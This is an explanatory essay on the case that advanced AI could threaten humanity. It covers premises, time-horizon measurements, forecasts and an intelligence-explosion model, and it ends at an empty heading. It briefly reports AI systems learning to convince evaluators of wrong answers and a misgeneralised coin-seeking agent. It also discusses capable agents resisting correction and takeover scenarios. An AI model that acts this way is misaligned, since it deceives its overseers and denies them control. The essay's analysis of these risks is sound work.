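# The case that advanced AI gravely threatens humanity, and the charge that doubters show status quo bias

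## What the warning says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people otherwise need intelligence to do, such as hold a conversation, write software or plan a project. Some researchers have long warned that such machines could slip out of human control. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The warning now appears in official assessments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section on loss of control, which records wide disagreement among experts. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

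The warning comes in several versions. Most of them amount to four claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI will reach human-level ability.
2. AI will then go far beyond human ability.
3. Such AI will act independently, and on aims that its makers did not intend.
4. The result could be a catastrophe for humanity, up to and including extinction.

Philosophers and researchers divide the argument into premises differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six: that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful planning systems; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; that some of the unsafe ones will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;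 and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses only two: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If either premise is false, humanity survives. A doubter therefore needs to reject only one premise, but does need to specify which.

Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so the probability that all of them are true is the probability of claim 1, times that of claim 2 given claim 1, and so on to the last claim. Someone who assigns 80% at every step gets about 41% for the whole chain, while someone who assigns 50% gets about 6%. Their results differ more than sixfold, even though neither thinks any single step is unlikely.

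The four claims, and therefore the product, cover only disasters that AI causes on its own. People could also do enormous harm with AI that obeys them perfectly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

### How a model becomes an agent

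A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Engineers use a training procedure to find the weights rather than writing them by hand.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Developers collect an immense amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives the true next token, "Paris", a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. According to Bengio and colleagues,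 this process continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program well, a model has to learn much of the structure of proofs and programs.

The result is a model that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive high scores more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics and coding.

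Up to this point, the model turns one input into one output and stops. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. To make one, developers surround the model with ordinary software called scaffolding. The software gives the model a goal in plain language and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a memory file and a command line. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the model writes the next action. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. Developers can use the same model in a chatbot and in an agent.

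Such agents are now in everyday use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) reported that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. AI developers generate about 75% of their new code with AI. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models answer around 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. As of December 2026, reliability is still uneven, but agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, listed multi-day projects and mathematics that calls for new insight among the things AI could not do, so their list is out of date.

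### Ability and autonomy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all non-physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and checks for it with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. That standard is easier to meet in that a well-educated adult cannot do the work of both a tax lawyer and a chip designer, but harder in that a system fails if it lacks a single basic faculty such as long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, partly because it argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Because definitions differ, two forecasts of when AGI will arrive may disagree only because the forecasters had different systems in mind.

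Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The warning can be made without assuming superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible therefore weaken the argument but do not refute it.

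AGI and superintelligence are both levels of ability. Autonomy is something else: how long and how widely a system acts without a human deciding each step. Imagine a system that knows more biology than any living scientist, but that only answers questions. It returns a page of text and does nothing until someone types again. Its ability is extraordinary and its autonomy close to nil. Now imagine a mediocre office agent with access to a firm's mailbox and bank account, which runs all weekend with nobody watching. It misreads an invoice on Friday night and has paid it forty times by Monday. The office agent is far less able, and yet it does its damage directly, whereas the biology system can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. (That is not always a comfort, if the answers are persuasive or the readers have bad intentions.)

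A system's ability comes mostly from training, while its autonomy depends heavily on which tools people connect to it, which accounts they let it use, and how often they check on it. Definitions of AGI often overlook autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on psychological tests leaves out autonomous action, so a system could meet it and still do nothing without being prompted.

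The two are related, because there is little point in leaving an agent to work alone for long if it cannot recover from its own mistakes. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the time horizon of leading systems on certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months. A system with an eight-hour time horizon may finish in twenty minutes what would take a programmer a working day. The measure indicates how much work people could hand over to an AI, which may differ from how much they have handed over.

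### Aims that nobody intended

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. "Aim" is shorthand for behaviour that keeps steering towards the same result and works around obstacles, and it need not imply an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities only by what a system observably does, without assuming it is conscious.

Misalignment is possible because training rewards whatever scores well, and the score may not capture what the developers wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. Even when the score is sound, a system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored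 it and travelled to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it was not pursuing the intended goal.

Claim 3 therefore contains two separate things to prove. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises in simpler terms, separates the claim that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods from the claim that some capable systems will have goals that conflict with human ones. An office agent that pays an invoice forty times is autonomous and faulty, but it does not resist correction when the accountant returns. This difference is central for Carlsmith, because a capable agent with the wrong aims might try to stop people from correcting it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

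### What would count as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some surveys and forecasting tournaments cover a different outcome, such as extinction alone, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so their results are not interchangeable.

In a permanent loss of control, unlike extinction, people might survive, perhaps even comfortably, but AI systems would control what happens and nobody could reverse that. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" a little more broadly, for cases where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly, so some of their scenarios would be recoverable. Carlsmith treats whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe as a separate question, because he does not assume that humans should keep power in all circumstances.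 He is concerned with a loss that AI systems impose.

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be worse than any in living memory, but it would not be an existential catastrophe unless something else prevented recovery. The Black Death may have killed about the same share of the people then alive, and the societies it struck recovered.

Some of these outcomes include others. Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than a death toll that high. But a person might well think a loss of control that kills no one is more likely than mass death. The same person could therefore answer 3% to one survey and 15% to another without changing their mind, because the surveys ask about different outcomes.

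The catastrophe also does not have to be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two paths. In the decisive path, something like an uncontrollable superintelligence openly takes over. In the accumulative path, smaller harms erode economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This second path does not need all four claims, because it could unfold with AI well short of superintelligence.

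### Two meanings of the status quo bias objection

Many people reject the warning before considering its specific claims. In the debate that follows, the phrase "status quo bias objection" can refer to two opposing arguments.

Status quo bias can mean the doubter's objection that the scenario departs too far from the present world to be believed. In an invented dialogue in *Addressing some more common counterarguments*, a character called Bob says, "The world feels continuous." He adds that most predictions of the end of the world come from conspiracy theorists or odd religions, and that AI takeovers happen in science fiction. Professionals have made similar remarks. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, opens by calling the rise of a murderous superintelligence a well-known Hollywood plotline. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher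 recalls that colleagues were too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction.

It can also mean the believer's reply that this reaction is itself a bias. *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving*, a personal newsletter, describes a man in Hawaii who kept trimming his front yard during a tsunami warning because he was sure it would be nothing. On this account, people reject the risk from AI because they expect the future to resemble the past.

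The reply uses "status quo bias" loosely. Strictly, the term means favouring an option because it is the existing one, as when someone keeps an old insurance plan merely because it is the old one. Expecting the future to resemble the present is a belief rather than a preference, so the man in Hawaii is a better example of normalcy bias, which is underestimating the chance or severity of a disaster because life has so far gone on as usual. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* even uses status quo bias in the strict sense to explain why people fear AI and other new technologies, arguing that they overvalue what they already have. Since each side can accuse the other of status quo bias, neither can use the accusation in place of an argument about one of the four claims.

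## Will AI reach the general ability of human experts?

The first of the four claims is that AI will match skilled humans across nearly all non-physical work. People who believe it usually argue from three premises:

1. AI's ability has risen steadily as developers have applied more computing power and better methods.
2. Those inputs are still growing.
3. No known barrier lies between today's systems and human level.

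The argument is inductive, so all three premises could be true and the conclusion false. Growth could stop a little short of human level, or there could be a barrier nobody has found yet. But it is hard to argue that human-level AI is impossible in principle. A human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so at least one kind of physical system can do what a human expert does. The serious dispute is whether present methods can produce human-level AI, and how soon.

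### Measuring ability in hours

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. Skilled contractors work through most of the tasks as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. AI agents then try each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

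p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

where *h* is the human time, *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *H*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, so it is always shorter.

A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

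The horizon has grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 from 2023 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the guess much too conservative. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks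 to METR's suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The recent figures are much rougher than the old ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were hard enough to tell strong models apart. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. By May METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. These problems could not account for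 a ninetyfold rise between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but they are large enough that the difference between a doubling time of three months and one of five deserves little weight.

An hour of human time may not be a fixed unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it is one. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have inflated the growth rate for those years. This does not explain why growth stayed fast afterwards, when the horizon was well past 30 minutes.

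*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the complaint to every measure of AI ability. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating, but no scale of AI ability has points that always represent the same improvement. Progress that looks exponential on one measure could look flat on another. This is a good reason to distrust arguments from the shape of a curve, including the argument that AI is "hitting a wall". It is a much weaker objection to the observation that AI can now do things it recently could not.

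Some of those things have little to do with METR's tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption of computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula in which each clause has three terms. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis. Ten days earlier, an internal Anthropic model had found the core of a second refutation without human input. In November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026). Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored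 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

The first premise is therefore well supported for work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and inputs, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily in those fields because a computer can score the answers automatically. The speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

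### A worked extrapolation

Suppose that a horizon of *H*₀ hours doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or about 54 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.75 times (log₂ 54) to reach a month.

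| Doubling time | Time from 3.1 to 167 hours | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 21 months | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | September 2029 |

The projected date depends heavily on whether the horizon keeps doubling, but only a little on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was half as long, the date would be one doubling later, which is four months on the middle row.

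*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been able to expand reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The mechanism is plausible, but the November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

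The extrapolation also assumes that a month of work differs from an hour of work only in length. METR (2026) doubts this in a note on the measure's limitations. The tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. A programmer who spends a month on a project will probably spend part of it finding out what colleagues want and changing the plan when they change their minds. An AI could reach a horizon of 167 hours on METR's scale and still be poor at working with colleagues in this way.

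A system that succeeds 80% of the time on month-long tasks would waste one working month in five. That may be tolerable for software that someone can test and discard, but not for a company's taxes. METR does not try to measure the length of task that a system can complete 99% of the time, partly because it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

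### Whether the inputs will keep growing

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow too.

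So the second premise is true today, although chip sales are growing more slowly than they were. It won't stay true indefinitely. At 2.5-fold a year, sales of computing power would rise nearly a hundredfold in five years. Cheaper and better chips can account for some of that increase, but much of the rest would have to come from higher spending, and no industry can multiply its spending that way for long. Anyone who argues from growing inputs is therefore assuming that AI will reach human level before the growth slows.

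Progress also depends on more than computing power. METR's horizons have been doubling about twice as fast as chip sales, so better methods, or a larger share of the available chips, must account for much of the progress. Methods are harder to forecast than chips. The jump from chatbots to reasoning models came from a change in training that few people outside the AI labs had predicted, and nobody can say when the next change like that will come. AI may speed up the search for better methods, but that matters more for the second claim than for this one.

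### Tests and jobs

Critics of the time horizon have mostly accepted the measurements and disputed what people infer from them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's office workers. METR itself rejects that inference. Its contractors start each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who knows the project would be much faster. Most jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks.

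By late 2026, OpenAI had published direct evidence on this point from testing its agents on real research tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the main figures. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a model after training. If agents have roughly even odds on METR's week-long tasks and on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour ones, then their horizon is 10 to 20 times shorter on real work.

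Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a bigger gap by requiring 80% success. He compares horizons projected from METR's data with horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google for the same models, and finds the projections too long by factors of 33 and 41. For the best models in September, he projects a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, so that estimate would be about twelve minutes.

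The twelve-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the 46% success rate on tasks of several hours, unless success declines very gradually with length. Naam discusses one possible explanation, which is that some of the tasks are impossible. Staff who give work to an agent do not always know whether the work can be done, because the idea may be wrong or the data missing. If a quarter of the tasks at each length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. To compare agents fairly with its own researchers, OpenAI would need to measure how often the researchers complete the same tasks.

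Even a large gap only delays the extrapolation if it stays the same size. A factor of 15 is about four doublings, so the delay is 16 months if a doubling takes four months and 27 if it takes seven. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the extrapolation from METR's tasks will fail as a forecast of real work, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

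AI falls short of human experts most clearly in work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar trial at Epoch AI, in which six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

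The objection that tests differ from jobs has therefore held up better in 2026 than most objections, but the older version, that AI does well only on exam questions and puzzles, no longer holds. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

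### LeCun's missing parts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies the third premise. He thinks language models lack parts that general intelligence needs, and that making them bigger will not supply them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described the most important one, a world model, which predicts how a situation would change if the system took a given action. The system can use it to try out plans internally and pick the best. LeCun wants the world model to predict only what matters, just as someone who sees a glass slide off a table knows it will break but does not try to predict where each splinter will land.

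He also thinks text is a poor source to learn from. By age four, a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and has learned from it how objects move, fall and block one another. People rarely write such things down, because everyone knows them.

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is mathematical. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

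P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a one in 20,000 chance. By this reasoning, models should almost always fail at long tasks.

They are not hopeless, so at least one assumption is wrong, probably the assumption that errors are permanent. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. Training that rewards correct final answers also rewards models for noticing their own mistakes. Week-long software tasks and original proofs are strong evidence against LeCun's argument in this form.

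A defender of LeCun could answer that these agents are no longer plain language models, since developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and memory. This may well be true, but it supports the believers' first claim, which is about AI in general. If developers can add the missing parts one at a time to existing systems, those parts are not much of a barrier. Another part of LeCun's case concerns the physical world, and most of that falls outside a claim about non-physical work.

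His point about learning is harder to answer. A person can pick up a new job from a few weeks of scattered experience and keep improving for years, whereas a language model needs enormous amounts of training data, and its weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. METR's contrast between a newcomer and an experienced employee is of the same kind. Success on tasks that require no prior context, even week-long ones, is weak evidence that AI can learn a job this way. If it cannot, AI may remain at the level of a brilliant freelancer on the first day and fall short of human experts in every occupation that relies on accumulated experience.

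### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that the last two stages have their own speed limits. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and work to suit the motors. In medicine or aviation, mistakes can do so much harm that firms and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

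All this could be true of an AI that already matched human experts, since it concerns adoption rather than ability. But the essay also argues that slow adoption limits ability, because a system has to do consequential work to become good at it, and people will not let it do much of that work until it is good. Self-driving cars improved slowly for this reason. If the same holds for law or management, slow adoption would delay human-level AI as well as its effects.

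Believers reply that the comparison with electric motors does not hold for an AI with the level of ability in dispute. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI that matched skilled people at non-physical work could do much of its own installation, such as reading the company's files and asking the staff what they need. It could also use the same software and email accounts as a human employee, so the company would have less to change.

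The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The United Nations panel reported that AI developers generate most of their new code with AI, so adoption has been fast in one industry. But software is an unusually easy case, because programmers can test the output immediately and don't need anyone's permission to use the tool. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, as his position predicts. The year's results in mathematics weaken the expectation that AI's abilities would advance slowly, but they are little evidence that hospitals or courts will quickly hand their work over to AI.

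### When forecasters expect it

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

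Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does.

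| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| 25% probability by, if it happens | 2039 | |
| 75% probability by, if it happens | 2065 | |

People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, but that ignores the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the overall chance passes one half only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since a median forecast need not belong to any single forecaster.)

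Other estimates are far shorter. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years, and Latent Space reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that Greg Brockman of OpenAI says AGI is already here. Some of the difference must come from definitions, since a system that is superb at mathematics but mediocre at running a meeting fails the panel's test, which requires success in every occupation.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% horizon, which avoids disagreement about definitions. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's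 was 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so if the trend continued, AI would reach eight hours between October 2026 and March 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and they made their forecasts before the autumn's results. But they were too cautious on the one part of their forecast that can already be checked, which is some reason to think that their date for AGI is too late as well.

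## Would AI then go far beyond human ability?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

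Good's argument is the best-known one for the second claim, that AI will go beyond human level to superintelligence. But it assumes most of what a doubter would want shown, because it starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone. Even if that machine were better than any engineer at designing machines, the next improvement could be slight or take longer than the last.

### Chalmers's three premises

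The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that people could see which steps it needs:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is that, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

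"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

The first premise is close to the claim that AI will match human experts. To defend the second, Chalmers argues that people will probably create human-level AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy would only be closer to the human original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. This premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers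 thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

The third premise is the main step in Good's argument. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the extra intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, the new system can build one that is 10% better again. After 49 such generations, intelligence has risen a hundredfold. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, even though each machine builds a better one forever. Chalmers calls the assumption of at least proportionate gains the proportionality thesis, and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

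Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could rise a hundredfold. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible example. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would follow only if they rose along with it or if a better programmer could build them into the next system. An explosion in programming ability might therefore greatly increase scientific ability but leave political wisdom roughly unchanged.

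### Progress that simply continues

AI could become superintelligent without any feedback loop. Human researchers could keep improving it with more chips, more data and better methods, as they have so far. For progress to stop near human level, something would have to be special about that level. The food supply and the size of the birth canal limited how large a human brain could grow, and neither limits a data centre. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players and kept improving. In mathematics, AI has proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

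A better reason to expect a slowdown is that language models learn from what people have written, and a perfect imitator of human experts would be only as good as they are. Reinforcement learning removes this limit wherever a computer can check the answer, because a model can earn a high score for a proof that no human would have found. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a peace treaty or a business strategy was wise, and people can only score such work as well as they understand it. Ordinary progress could therefore produce a system that is not superintelligent because it is far beyond humans in mathematics and programming but only competent at diplomacy.

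Once developers have trained one AI that matches a good engineer, they can run many copies of it, day and night, faster than a person works. A hundred thousand such copies might outdo any engineering firm, even if none of them was a genius. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends mostly on the definition, but it would have many of the same effects.

If AI advances only through ordinary progress, superintelligence may take decades, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. A feedback loop could shorten that to years or months.

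### A simple model of the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a two-part loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better at AI research, and that workforce produces still better AI systems. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback does not by itself imply runaway growth. The outcome depends on how much each round of research adds.

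Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do in a month, and let *I* be all the research that anyone has done so far. Suppose that

S = I^r

and that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the AI researchers also work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

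2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
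| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |

If *r* is 1.5, the first doubling and the infinitely many after it all happen within about 58 months. Software cannot become infinitely good, so in practice it reaches a physical limit and *r* falls. The model doesn't show where that limit is. A thousandfold gain in *S* also doesn't mean that AI is a thousand times as clever, since *S* only measures how much research it gets done.

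The model applies once AI does nearly all the research. Until then, progress will speed up for a while whatever *r* is, because AI is adding to the research people already do. An acceleration in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that *r* is above 1.

### Estimating *r*

Nobody has a reliable figure for *r* in AI software. AI companies keep most of the necessary records secret, and they have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced an improvement. The value could also change as research goes on.

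Figures that the philosopher David Thorstad cites as evidence of diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) also give a rough value of *r* for computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in all. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over the same period, so keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much yearly research effort, which is a little over four doublings. If total effort grew in the same proportion as yearly effort, each doubling of research brought about five doublings of capacity, so *r* was about 5.

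A loop with *r* at 5 would speed up quickly, with each doubling taking little more than half as long as the last. The figure for chips can't be assumed to hold for AI software, which is a different technology, and much of the progress in chips came from expensive new factories as well as research. But it does show that *r* can stay well above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find. Evidence of diminishing returns alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how quickly returns diminish.

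### AI research at Anthropic

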